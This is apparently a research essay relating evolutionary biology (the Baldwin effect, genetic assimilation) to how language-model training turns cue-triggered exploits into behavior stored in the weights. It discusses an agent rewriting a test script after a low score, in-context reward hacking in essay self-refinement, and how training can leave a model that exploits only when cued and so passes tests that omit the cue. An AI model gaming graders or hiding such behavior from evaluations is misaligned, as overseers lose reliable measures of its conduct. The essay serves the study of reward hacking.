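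He tested this with 100 simulated individuals that each had 20 genes, all either 1 or 0. Fitness was the number of 1s, and an individual could correct one 0 by learning during its life. When learning carried no penalty, only about 15% of the final population had all 1s in their genes, roughly what mutation and reproduction would produce if selection did not favor the inborn solution. When learning carried a penalty of half a fitness point, the figure was about 90%. The population reached the best score faster with learning than without it, even with the penalty. It got there fastest when learning had no penalty, although few individuals then had the full solution in their genes.

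### Neural networks that inherit their starting weights

In later models, evolution sets a neural network's starting weights, and the network then learns by gradient descent, making small adjustments that reduce its error. Keesing and Stork (1991), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, used this approach with networks that recognized digits. Too little training slowed evolution because it left the fitness landscape too rough, and too much slowed it because networks could learn well from almost any starting weights. Inborn skill evolved faster when networks received random amounts of training, since some always had little time to learn.

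Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, applied the idea to a family of tasks. They gave each network ten points from a sine wave with a random height and position, let it take five steps of gradient descent, and scored it on ten other points from the same wave. Offspring inherited the parent's starting weights with small random changes, but nothing the parent had learned. No fixed curve could fit all the waves. After 20,000 generations, an evolved network's inherited weights produced the shape the tasks shared, a sine wave, before any learning, and five steps were enough to fit it to a particular wave.

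An inherited advantage can also appear only after learning begins. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained copies of each network, selected parents by how well the trained copies performed, and passed on only the untrained weights. On a task of matching items to their attributes, 4,000 generations of this selection did not improve performance before training, but cut the number of passes through the data needed to learn the task from 1,597 to 148. In a separate task, evolved networks kept a pole balanced for about 5 of a possible 1,000 time steps, no better than networks that had neither evolved nor learned.

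This is close to what Mayley's account predicts. Midler and Pan Vazquez scored the networks only after training, so a network got no extra credit for performing well at the start. Someone who tested only the untrained networks would have concluded that evolution had achieved nothing. A test of a language model's first attempts could likewise miss the effect of training if the model became quicker to rediscover an exploit after a failure but no more likely to use it on the first try.

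A study of chess agents suggests that the effect of learning can also change over time. Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, evolved small networks that adjust the moves proposed by a fixed chess program. In some populations, the networks also learned during each game but did not pass on what they learned. Against a different chess program, populations that learned kept exploring and developed distinct styles of play, while those that did not learn tended to stay with whichever good set of genes they found early. When the opponent was the same program that proposed the moves, the networks evolved to leave those moves almost unchanged, whatever the difference in skill.

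Early on, the ten populations that learned varied less than the ten that did not in how often they followed the program's top choice. From generation 34 they varied more, and by generation 50 their variance was 2.36 times as large. The evidence for the generation 50 difference is weak, because it was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Resendez Prado also says that demonstrating the full Baldwin effect would require tracking assimilation over hundreds of generations, whereas these runs lasted 50. Ge and Cheng (2026), in *Neuroevolution Arena*, warn that evolving some layers of a network while training others doesn't by itself demonstrate the effect.

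### Cost, stability and closeness

Whether learning puts an individual at a disadvantage depends partly on when its performance is measured. Mayley contrasts individuals that earn fitness throughout their lives, and so earn less while they are still learning, with individuals that a researcher scores only after they have finished learning. In the second case, learning carries no disadvantage unless the researcher adds a penalty. Many AI agents are scored similarly. If a grader scores only the final attempt, an exploit that took five tries to find gets the same score as one the agent used immediately, so the score gives no advantage to a model that needs no retries.

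The environment also has to stay stable for long enough. Turney argues that selection will replace learning with instinct only where the same behavior remains useful, because learning can follow changes that are too fast for evolution. For example, Fernando and colleagues used a simulated cheetah that had to run forward in one episode and backward in the next. They compared "Baldwinian" populations, which returned to their inherited weights before each episode, with "Lamarckian" ones, which kept their learned weights and passed them on.

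The Baldwinian cheetahs did best and could run both ways, while the Lamarckian ones learned only to run backward. This ranking is tentative because it comes from only five evolutionary runs. Selection raised the Baldwinian populations' learning rates instead of replacing learning, since no fixed way of running could succeed in both directions. But when the cheetahs had to match a target speed that rose slightly each episode, the Lamarckian ones did better, because the weights that suited one speed were a good start for the next. Training a language model on its own transcripts is more like the Lamarckian condition, because what the model worked out in one attempt goes into the weights it starts the next with.

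Finally, the learned solution has to be close to one that inheritance can produce. Mayley repeated his experiment with a scrambled relationship between genes and traits, so that making a single learned correction inborn required changing 19 of the 20 genes. Individuals still learned, but the corrections never became inborn, and adding a penalty for learning made little difference. He deliberately chose an extreme case and expected learned corrections to become inborn more easily in most systems.

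Downing thinks closeness is a serious problem for brains. Learning adjusts the strength of individual connections, and a human brain has about 100 trillion of them, but a few tens of thousands of genes lay out the wiring only coarsely. It is therefore hard to say what it would mean for genes to take over a learned behavior. A chess player's openings have no obvious genetic counterpart, although a descendant might inherit a better memory for sequences. Downing is willing to count this broader kind of inheritance as a Baldwin effect. The problem is smaller in artificial networks whose genes specify them more directly, and Watson and Wiles, in *The rise and fall of learning*, report clear assimilation in networks whose learning rate could evolve.

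Hinton and Nowlan saw a related obstacle to Lamarckian inheritance. To write a learned trait into its genes, an organism would need to work out which genetic changes would produce that trait, and the route from genes through development and learning to behavior is usually too complicated to reverse. The equivalent problem is much easier for a language model, because the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of a recorded output.

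## What a training update reinforces when the behavior came from the context

Suppose an agent rewrites a test script after seeing a low score, and the attempt earns full marks. Training can make that output more probable, but only in relation to some input, and the developer chooses whether the input still contains the low score. The basic rule for such updates is the policy gradient. After one attempt, it changes the weights by

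Δθ = η × A × ∇ log π(y | x, h)

Here θ is the model's weights and Δθ is the change in them. Under the policy π, the model writes output y with probability π(y | x, h) when its input contains the task x and the cue h. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. The advantage A measures how much better the attempt scored than the model's average. The update makes the output more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

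A model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the log probability is a sum with one term for each token:

log π(y | x, h) = log π(y₁ | x, h) + log π(y₂ | x, h, y₁) + …

In each conditional probability, the model wrote the tokens to the left of the bar, and everything to the right, including the low score, is the context they are conditioned on. The update therefore makes the model more likely to edit the script when the context includes a low score. It may also start editing scripts without a low score, because the same weights produce its behavior in both situations.

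### Three ways to train on the same attempt

Once the model has produced a successful attempt with the cue in its input, the developer can train on it in three ways:

Keep the cue: A × ∇ log π(y | x, h)

Remove the cue: A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Remove the cue and correct for it: w × A × ∇ log π(y | x), where w = π(y | x) / π(y | x, h)

The ordinary policy gradient keeps the cue in the input during the update. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to hard mathematics problems. The model writes itself a hint from a reference solution, and the hint stays in the input for both the attempt and the update. The final test omits the hint.

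Removing the cue is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to produce without a prompt what it produced with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method to get the effect of a long prompt without using up input space. Context distillation adjusts the model's predictions without the prompt until they match the original model's predictions with it. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have this effect, because it teaches the model to expect text like the prompt.

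*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of update in a procedure much like the test-script example. The agent makes an attempt, receives feedback, writes a reflection and tries again. A policy-gradient update trains on the second attempt with the reflection still in the input. A further update uses only the successful second attempts and trains the model to produce them from the original task alone.

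Deleting the cue from the input may leave traces of it in the output, such as a remark that the last attempt failed. To remove such traces, *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* has the model rewrite its guided solutions without mentioning the guidance, then discards rewrites that contain certain keywords or reach a wrong answer.

Some newer methods also have the student, rather than the teacher, generate the output. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student generates text without the context, and a teacher that is given the context supplies the target probabilities for each token. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) applies this to an agent's own experience, using the same network as both teacher and student. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives formulas for both versions, which differ only in whether the teacher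 or the student samples the output. The difference could be large for a rare exploit, because a student without the context will seldom get past the first step and so gets little training on the later ones.

The removed context often varies from one example to the next. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student that cannot see the context minimizes a common measure of error by matching the teacher's average behavior across contexts. If the teacher uses an exploit 27% of the time in half the examples and 0.7% in the other half, the student should learn to use it about 14% of the time.

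The third option treats the cue as a source of bias. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out that answers written with a hint are not a fair sample of what the model would write without it. The importance weight w corrects for this by counting each answer less if the cue made it more likely. To see the effect on average, multiply the weight by how often the answer occurs with the cue:

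π(y | x, h) × π(y | x) / π(y | x, h) = π(y | x)

With this correction, the average update for a given set of advantages is the same as it would be without the cue in the context, although the individual samples differ. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses it for mathematics problems that the model fails on every unaided attempt, and *Beacon* (2026) uses it for visual reasoning.

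### An example with two adjustable numbers

A made-up model with two adjustable numbers, b and c, shows how much it matters whether the developer trains with the cue present or absent. On each task, the model either uses the exploit or works honestly. The log-odds of the exploit, log(p / (1 − p)) for an exploit rate of p, are b + c when the cue is present and b when it is absent. Log-odds of 0 mean a rate of 50%, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model starts with b = −5 and c = 4, and training adds 4 to the log-odds in whichever situation the developer trains on.

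| Training (all figures illustrative) | b | c | Exploit rate with cue | Exploit rate without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 4 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Keep the cue | −3 | 6 | 95% | 4.7% |
| Remove the cue | −1 | 4 | 95% | 27% |

With the cue in the input, b and c contribute equally to the log-odds, so they have the same gradient and each rises by 2. If the cue is removed, c has no effect on the output, and the whole increase goes to b.

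Both methods raise the exploit rate with the cue to 95%, so a developer who watched only that figure could not tell them apart. Keeping the cue in training also makes the exploit about seven times as common when the cue is absent, even though no training example rewarded the exploit without the cue. Removing the cue in training raises the uncued rate to 27%, the original model's rate with the cue. Context distillation that only matches the original model's probabilities would stop there, but training only on successful attempts would keep raising the rate.

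The equal split between b and c is an assumption. In a real network, the split depends on how much the computations with and without the cue overlap. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a developer can change the split. The researchers trained a small model on hard mathematics problems, giving it the opening of a human solution in half of the prompts. What it learned carried over to problems without the opening. When they also told the model during training to continue from the opening without repeating or referring to any of it, the model did better with the opening and worse without it, as if more of the learning had gone into c and less into b. They attribute this to less overlap between the model's reasoning with and without the opening. The experiment does not measure the split directly, since half of the training was on problems without the opening.

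Keeping the cue in the update can teach a useful skill better than removing it, contrary to what the example suggests. Liao and colleagues sampled with hints and found that average accuracy on tests without hints was 59.2% when they kept the hints in the update and 56.5% when they left them out. They found that the mismatch between sampling and training makes learning less stable, which the example's two-number model cannot show. The example is therefore more useful for predicting where an update pushes one behavior than for predicting which method produces the better model.

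### Why importance weights nearly erase a rare exploit

In the example, the exploit has a probability of 0.67% without the cue and 26.9% with it. Its importance weight is 0.0067 / 0.269, or about 1/40, so forty successful exploits count as much as one would without the correction.

The next table shows the average push on b at the start of training, with A set to 1 for an exploit and 0 for honest work. Each push is the exploit's rate in the samples, times its weight, times one minus its current probability given the input used for the update. The last factor is the slope of the exploit's log probability with respect to b.

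| Method | Calculation | Average push on b |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cue | 0.269 × (1 − 0.269) | 0.197 |
| Remove the cue | 0.269 × (1 − 0.0067) | 0.267 |
| Remove and correct | 0.269 × 1/40 × (1 − 0.0067) | 0.0067 |

The corrected push grows slowly as the exploit becomes more common. Raising b from −5 to −1 takes more than 20 times as many small steps with the correction as without it. A behavior with a probability of zero would get no push, however often it succeeded with the cue.

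Nath and colleagues reach a similar result for useful skills. In their analysis, the extra benefit of guidance is proportional to p(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the model's success rate without guidance and k is the number of unaided attempts. The factor p appears because learning depends on the model having some chance of finding the answer alone, and (1 − p)ᵏ appears because the model gets help only when every unaided attempt fails. Guidance therefore helps most on problems the model can occasionally solve alone, and hardly at all on those it never could. If k is 16 and the quality of the guidance stays the same, the benefit is largest at a success rate of about 6%.

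This is a problem for developers who want to teach a model something new, and many of them weaken the correction. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on solutions from a stronger one. They found that training reinforced tokens the model was already likely to write and neglected unlikely ones, which may have contained the reasoning it lacked. They show that the push on a token with probability p is at most proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a rare token. They replace the ratio r with r / (r + 0.1), which makes the push about nine times as strong for a token with a probability of 0.67%.

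Nath and colleagues also boost unlikely tokens. They dropped a standard limit on the size of the importance ratio because training with the limit diverged after about 50 steps. A developer who hopes importance weighting will keep rare exploits out of the model's weights therefore needs to check which version the training program uses.

A real exploit also consists of many tokens, and these methods calculate a separate weight for each. The model may be very unlikely to open the test script without the cue, but once it has, the remaining edits are probably about as likely with or without the cue, so their weights will be close to 1. Training should then barely change how often the model begins the exploit, but could make it better at finishing it. These effects would be hard to separate by counting only successful exploits.

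### Penalties without the cue

Training with the cue kept in the context raised how often the model in the example used the exploit without the cue, from 0.7% to 4.7%. A developer can reverse this increase by including tasks without the cue where the exploit scores worse than honest work. Updates on those tasks lower b and do not change c.

| Stage (all figures illustrative) | b | c | Exploit rate with cue | Exploit rate without cue |
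|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training with the cue kept | −3 | 6 | 95% | 4.7% |
| After penalties without the cue | −5 | 6 | 73% | 0.7% |
| After further training on both | −5 | 8 | 95% | 0.7% |

The penalties at first reduce the exploit in both situations, because b counts in both. If the developer keeps rewarding the exploit when the cue is present, that training raises b and c together while the penalties push b back down, so c keeps growing. Compared with before any training, the final model uses the exploit three and a half times as often with the cue but exactly as rarely without it, so it would pass a test that left out the cue.

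Penalties also weaken as exploits become rarer, because a grader can only penalize an exploit the model produces. At an exploit rate of 4.7%, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain at least one exploit, compared with about one in twenty at 0.7%. Penalties also work only if the grader catches the exploit. If it accepts a rewritten test script on uncued tasks too, those tasks will raise b.

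In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found this kind of influence in a tiny network trained on multiplication. When the grader accepted a wrong answer to some questions and rejected the same answer to others, the rejections made that answer less likely across questions. Giving each question its own copy of the network removed the influence, which is good evidence that it came from shared weights. However, the questions differed in content rather than in whether a cue was present.

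The prompt in a training update determines which tendencies the update strengthens. Recontextualization also uses this principle, by training on an answer as if a different prompt had produced it.

### Closer to Lamarck than to Baldwin

In the Baldwin effect, parents pass on only the ability to learn a trait, whereas Lamarckian inheritance would pass on the trait itself. Lamarckian inheritance would require working backward from a learned trait to its genes, an obstacle that Hinton and Nowlan saw and that also arises in computing. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney expected this step to be impractical for most interesting problems. In one of his programs, the genes influenced how the computer built a decision tree from data, and no known method could recover the genes from a finished tree.

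The policy gradient avoids this step because it requires only a small change in the weights that makes the output more likely. When a developer removes the cue and trains the model on the successful second attempt, training puts the act itself into the weights, which is close to Lamarck's idea. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) suggests that evolving computer programs can be seen as Lamarckian, because random mutation and copying are often not the only drivers of their evolution.

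Training, like natural selection, still needs variation. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's advantage depends on how its score compares with the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Liao and colleagues give the chance of a mixed result, with both successes and failures, as 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ, where G is the number of attempts and p is the probability that each succeeds. If the exploit is the only way to score, eight attempts at the rates in the example produce a mixed result 5% of the time without the cue and 92% of the time with it.

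The cue thus produces the behavior that training reinforces, just as heat produced the crossveinless flies that Waddington needed for breeding. Liao and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in practice. Under ordinary GRPO, one small model never produced a correct attempt on 40.2% of training problems, and hints cut this to 30.0%.

However, attempts by one model with the same weights differ only by chance, much like the flies in the inbred lines that failed to assimilate the trait. Selection among attempts still works, because the update changes the weights to make what happened by chance in a successful attempt more likely.

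The numbers b and c have rough counterparts in the breeding experiments. In the threshold model of Waddington's flies, b corresponds to how close a fly's development is to losing the vein at normal temperatures, and c to how much heat lowers the threshold. Waddington's selection mainly raised b, so the trait eventually appeared without heat. Selection for hornworms that responded to heat mainly raised c, and caterpillars kept cool stayed black. Training with the cue kept in the input can raise both b and c.

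### Which predictions from biology survive

The hiding effect persists if the developer keeps the cue, just as easy learning weakens selection for an inborn solution in evolution. In the example, the push on b falls from 0.197 to 0.045 once the exploit rate with the cue reaches 95%, because there is little left to gain. If the developer then removes the cue and continues to train on successful attempts, the push jumps to 0.91, because the exploit is still rare without the cue and the model now supplies successful examples of it almost every time.

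In Mayley's simulations, a learned trait usually became inborn only if learning carried a penalty. This pattern does not carry over to the example, where b rises even though relying on the cue carries no penalty and the score never favors a model that can do without it. Because behavior with and without the cue depends on shared weights, training can make the uncued exploit more common even when selection does not favor it.

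Experiments support two other predictions, that stable conditions favor fixed traits and that reliable cues in changing conditions favor flexibility. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested both in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The networks came to rely on their weights when the task stayed the same throughout training, and on the prompt when the task kept changing and the prompt was accurate.

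The one exception was a task of labeling handwritten characters, in which networks with perfectly accurate prompts kept using them even when the labels never changed. Biologists would expect flexibility to disappear in such a stable environment if maintaining it is a disadvantage. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may have almost no disadvantage for a network, or that memorizing the labels may be too hard.

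They claim that the two systems are similar in function, not in mechanism. They also leave open whether learning from the prompt early in training helps a network store the solution in its weights sooner, which would be the closest equivalent of the Baldwin effect.

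## When transformers stop relying on context and store the answer

Ku and colleagues' experiments belong to a line of research on small transformers that can answer the same question in two ways. The researchers put the answer in the prompt and keep it the same throughout training, so a network can either copy it or memorize it. They then test the network on prompts where only one method works. This is harder with a large language model, because nobody can be sure which answers its training data contained.

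### Separating copying from recall

Chan, Santoro and colleagues developed the basic experimental design in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, and gave every character a fixed number as its label. Each prompt showed eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. In some prompts, which they called bursty, the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times, so the network could copy its label.

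The researchers tested for copying by showing the network characters it had never seen, labeled 0 or 1 at random in each prompt, so memorized labels couldn't help. They tested for recall by keeping the training labels but asking the network to label a ninth character that didn't appear among the first eight, so it couldn't copy the answer from the prompt. The recall test is like checking whether an agent still uses an exploit when the prompt lacks the cue for it.

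Networks copied more and recalled less when more of the training prompts were bursty, when there were more characters to memorize, and when a character's label could change from one prompt to the next. Both abilities coexisted when some characters were much more common than others, roughly as words are in a natural language. The network then recalled the labels of common characters and copied the labels of new ones, but never memorized those of rare ones. People may respond to training data similarly. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) reports very similar effects in 530 people and in transformers when the diversity and repetition of examples varied.

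### Copying that appears and then fades

Chan and colleagues trained their networks for about 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained similar networks for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty prompts. The ability to copy emerged and then gradually disappeared, while recall slowly improved. The networks were already labeling every training example correctly, and their training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) kept falling, so neither figure would have shown a developer that copying was disappearing.

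This was surprising because every training prompt contained the answer, so the networks didn't need to memorize it. Singh and colleagues suspected that copying leaves a small error, because a network has to find the matching drawing among the others and its attention mechanism never picks out the match perfectly. A memorized label avoids this error, so training keeps pushing slightly toward memorization even when accuracy is perfect.

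Copying faded in networks of every depth tested, and also when word representations from a language model replaced the drawings. Training on more characters delayed the fading, and a penalty on large weights prevented it for as long as training ran. Copying also faded more slowly in wider networks, which suggests that copying and storing the answer compete for limited space in the network. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows how closely the two develop together in an even simpler network, a two-layer transformer. Nearly all of its learning occurred along four directions of weight change. Three built up copying, and one stored associations.

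### The stored answer can still need a cue

A network that no longer copies may still depend on the prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer network with only two labeled drawings per prompt. Their four tests can also detect a mixture of copying and recall.

| Test prompt | Network that copies | Network that recalls | Network that recalls only labels it sees in the prompt |
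|---|---|---|---|
| Characters have new labels, 0 and 1 | correct | chance | chance |
| Neither the character nor its label appears | chance | correct | chance |
| The correct label appears beside a different character | chance | correct | correct |
| The two characters' labels are swapped | gives the swapped label | gives the training label | gives the training label |

After copying faded, the network's behavior matched the last column. It got 98.7% of answers right when the correct label appeared beside a different character, but barely beat chance when the label was missing. It had stored which label belonged to which character, but could use that knowledge only when the label was somewhere in the prompt.

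The network had therefore swapped one cue for another. After training, a coding agent might similarly edit the test script without first seeing a low score, but only when the script is already open in its context. A tester who removed the low score and left the script open would wrongly conclude that the behavior no longer needed a cue.

The 2025 experiments also support the idea that imperfect matching causes the fading. Copying persisted when the prompt included the exact drawing used in the question, instead of another person's drawing of the same character. It also persisted under this change in the larger networks of the 2023 study, although copying fades so slowly there that it had not fully faded in the comparison run.

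### Varying stability and reliability

Ku and colleagues tested the predictions from biology by varying how stable the environment was and how reliable the cues were in two tasks they gave four-layer transformers.

In one task, the network sees ten points from a sine wave and predicts the wave's height at another position. All prompts in a training batch come from the same wave. Ku and colleagues made the cue less reliable by adding random noise to the points, and they controlled stability by changing the wave's height and position between batches:

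new wave = α × old wave + (1 − α) × random wave

When α is 0, each batch has an entirely new wave, and when α is 1, the wave never changes.

The other task uses the Omniglot characters, each with a label of 0 or 1. A prompt contains two labeled drawings, one of which shows the character the model must label. Reliability is the probability that a label in the prompt is correct, and it ranges from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%. Stability is measured by α, the correlation between a character's labels in successive batches. An α of 0.95 means that 2.5% of the labels change from one batch to the next.

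To find out which source a network relied on, they gave it an accurate prompt from a new task that could conflict with the current training task. They measured how far its answer was from the one in the prompt (E_prompt) and from the one that was correct in training (E_weights). The preference score is

S = E_weights / (E_prompt + E_weights)

A network that follows the prompt scores close to 1, and one that follows its weights scores close to 0. For example, a network whose error is 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the training answer scores 0.9. The score compares the two sources but doesn't measure how well the network performs. It also doesn't measure what the network would do without a prompt, so a network with a low score could still depend on some other part of the prompt.

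The experiments covered 819 networks trained in different settings. In the sine-wave task, the score fell as stability increased, most steeply as α approached 1. Accurate prompts raised the score at low and moderate stability but made almost no difference when the wave hardly changed. In the character task, the score depended mainly on how reliable the prompt was until α reached about 0.95, then dropped sharply.

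The sharp drop makes sense given how often the network sees each character. A batch has 128 questions, so if all characters are equally common, each comes up about once every 13 batches. At an α of 0.95, a character's label will have changed by its next appearance about a quarter of the time, so memorizing it isn't much use. At 0.999, this happens less than 1% of the time.

The sine-wave result is harder to interpret because the formula mixes old and new waves, which also makes the waves more alike. At an α of 0.9, the height and position of the wave eventually have only about 5% of the variance they have at an α of 0. The network could do quite well by storing one average wave, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from stability rather than this lack of variety. The character task avoids this problem because about half the labels are 1s however often they change.

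The exception was the character task with prompts that were always correct, where networks kept relying on the prompt even when labels were perfectly stable. Ku and colleagues offer explanations for this, but training may also have been too short. They stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas copying in the 2023 study began to fade only after more than 500,000. The networks in the two studies also differ in other ways, but the result is still only weak evidence that reliable prompts permanently prevent networks from storing the answer in their weights.

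### Why networks learn one method first

The two tasks also differed in which method the networks used first. In the character task with stable labels, networks started by using the prompt and gradually shifted toward relying on their weights, as in the earlier studies. In the sine-wave task with an α of 0.8, they started with a stored wave and only later began using the points in the prompt, especially when the points were accurate.

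Ku and colleagues' explanation is that a network first learns whichever method is easier and may later switch to the one that works better. Storing a single wave is easier than learning to fit a curve to any ten points in the prompt. With characters, finding a match in the prompt and copying its label is easier to learn than memorizing 1,623 labels, which takes a long time.

For each method, they added up the loss over a whole training run in which only that method could work. To test prompt use, they changed the answers constantly and gave perfect prompts. To test storage, they kept the answers fixed and made the prompts very noisy or useless. As they expected, storage had the lower total loss for sine waves, and prompt use had the lower total loss for characters.

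This measure mostly reflects how quickly a network learns each method, so it is not very surprising that it predicts which method comes first. Better evidence comes from an experiment that made storage easier by reducing the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. Prompts were 95% accurate, and labels rarely changed. With all the characters, networks relied on the prompt throughout. With only 100, the usual order reversed, and networks first relied on stored labels, scoring below 0.2, before switching to the prompt.

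The late switch to the prompt is a little puzzling, since stored labels should work well when there are so few to learn. The training schedule may partly explain it. Each character's label changed about 25 times during a run, and the schedule steadily shrank the weight updates, so a network would have relearned changed labels more slowly toward the end.

Cost means something different here than in Mayley's simulations of evolution, where each individual bore the cost of its own learning. For a transformer, most of the cost of learning to use prompts comes only once, during training.

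### Whether using the prompt first speeds up storage

Ku and colleagues compare the fading of prompt use with genetic assimilation. The outcomes look similar, but in these experiments a network could memorize the correct label without ever having copied it from the prompt, because the training program supplies that label whatever the network outputs. The researchers did not test whether early use of the prompt speeds up later storage, but other studies are relevant to that question.

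In some experiments, using the prompt slowed the storage of answers in the weights. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, taught transformers to learn from examples in a prompt, then trained them to match colored animals with positions on a grid. When they randomly blocked access to the examples, the networks learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but remembered more when tested without a prompt. Russin and colleagues explain that a network that succeeds by using the prompt makes few errors, so training changes its weights very little. This resembles the hiding effect in evolution.

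The effect can be large in language models. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on questions and answers about invented news, such as the definition of a new mathematical operation. The models learned much of the news this way. When the researchers put the news item before each training question, the models learned almost nothing they could use later without it. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found signs of a similar problem when the training prompts contained examples that closely resembled the question, although irrelevant examples at test time may also have distracted the model.

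In the other direction, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, studied training with helpful material in the context that the model is not trained to reproduce. They proved that in a simplified multi-step reasoning task, this material can exponentially reduce the number of training examples needed, provided the model can already learn from context. It does so by making the training signal more accurate.

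These findings may be compatible. A prompt that gives away the answer leaves little to learn, but one that helps with part of a difficult problem may let the model learn steps it would otherwise miss. Learning similarly helped selection at first in Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, then weakened it. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

Learning to store answers can also help a network learn to copy from context. In the 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, networks struggled to learn copying when the labels changed in every prompt and copying was the only method available. They learned it quickly once the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had already learned to use stored labels. Both methods use that layer, so learning to store answers had built part of what copying needs. There was also a slight sign that copying interfered with the stored method,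 which briefly got worse as copying formed.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation in which neither method has to help the other. They studied a model, simpler than a transformer, that learns to predict numbers from examples of a hidden linear rule. With more training data, its predictions for new rules first improved, then got worse as it began to fit only the 16 rules in its training set. They show that the general solution is approximately the memorized one without its finer details, and the model learns it first because it is simpler. In transformers, they delayed memorization by removing some of those details from the training rules without reducing the number of rules.

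As in the two-layer network, even the fully memorized solution in their model still depends on a cue from the prompt. The model has to compare the examples with its stored rules to find the one that applies.

### What carries over to agents

The networks in the fading studies and in Ku and colleagues' experiments had the cue in their input throughout training, as an agent does when its developer trains it on whole transcripts. The fading studies show that a network can move from using its context to using its weights even when the context always contains the answer and the score does not favor answering without it.

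Predicting when an agent would make the same change is harder. An exploit that graders accept on many tasks resembles a label that never changes, and a low score that always comes before the exploit resembles a reliable cue. But Ku and colleagues found that networks kept using the prompt when labels were perfectly stable and cues were perfectly reliable, while the 2023 study found that copying faded with much longer training. The comparison is also loose, because a label in a prompt gives the answer, whereas a low score only makes the exploit more likely.

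Reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only after the agent has tried it, which may never happen on tasks without the cue. Supervised training doesn't have this limit, because it pushes a network toward the correct answer even if the network would never have produced it.

Under GRPO, a task also stops changing the weights once every attempt at it gets full marks. Supervised training still rewards greater confidence in a correct answer, so the networks in the 2023 study kept changing long after they had reached perfect accuracy. An agent trained with GRPO that always succeeds with the cue might therefore stay dependent on it, because the small errors that seem to drive the fading would no longer affect training.

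Expert iteration and context distillation are closer to the small-model experiments, since both train the model to reproduce given outputs. But an exploit is a long series of actions, and the model learns it from its own transcripts instead of an answer key. A language model also starts with much stored knowledge and a well-developed ability to use its context, while these small networks had to learn both from scratch. So the number of training steps before copying fades in a small network is a poor guide to how long an agent's exploit would keep depending on its cue.

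## Exploits found through reflection, and what happens when a model is trained on them

Before training can fix an exploit in a model's weights, the model has to find it. Many exploits are so unlikely on a first attempt that a developer could sample thousands of transcripts without getting one. Feedback and retries improve the odds. Suppose an agent's chance of using an exploit is p₁ on its first attempt and, if it hasn't used it yet, p₂ on its second, and so on. The chance that it uses the exploit at least once in k attempts is

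1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

When the attempts are independent, every p is the same. If p is 0.01%, five attempts give a chance of about 0.05%. In a series of retries, later values of p can be much higher because the context already contains a low score and perhaps a plan to cheat. If the last four values are 0.5%, the total rises to about 2%. These figures are invented, but the formula separates the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of better-informed ones.

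### Higher scores for worse essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of in-context reward hacking, which needs no change to the weights. The researchers used GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge to improve 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and the writer revised it. The judge's scores rose well above the scores human readers gave, which fell in the last round.

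When the same model read each essay without the conversation, its scores were close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the conversation. The gap was statistically significant only when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was smaller with GPT-4. This limits what training on the essays could pass on, because a judge that hadn't seen the conversation would probably not have given the final essay an inflated score. A rewritten test script, by contrast, passes regardless of what came before it. Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model that repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement also made them more toxic.

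Past rewards can change behavior even when the agent writes no reflection. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave models math problems that they could solve directly or with a more expensive coding tool. A small Qwen model trained to use the tool did so on 57% of hard problems. After five easy problems that rarely needed the tool, with the decisions and rewards kept in the prompt, the model used it on only 17% of hard problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%.

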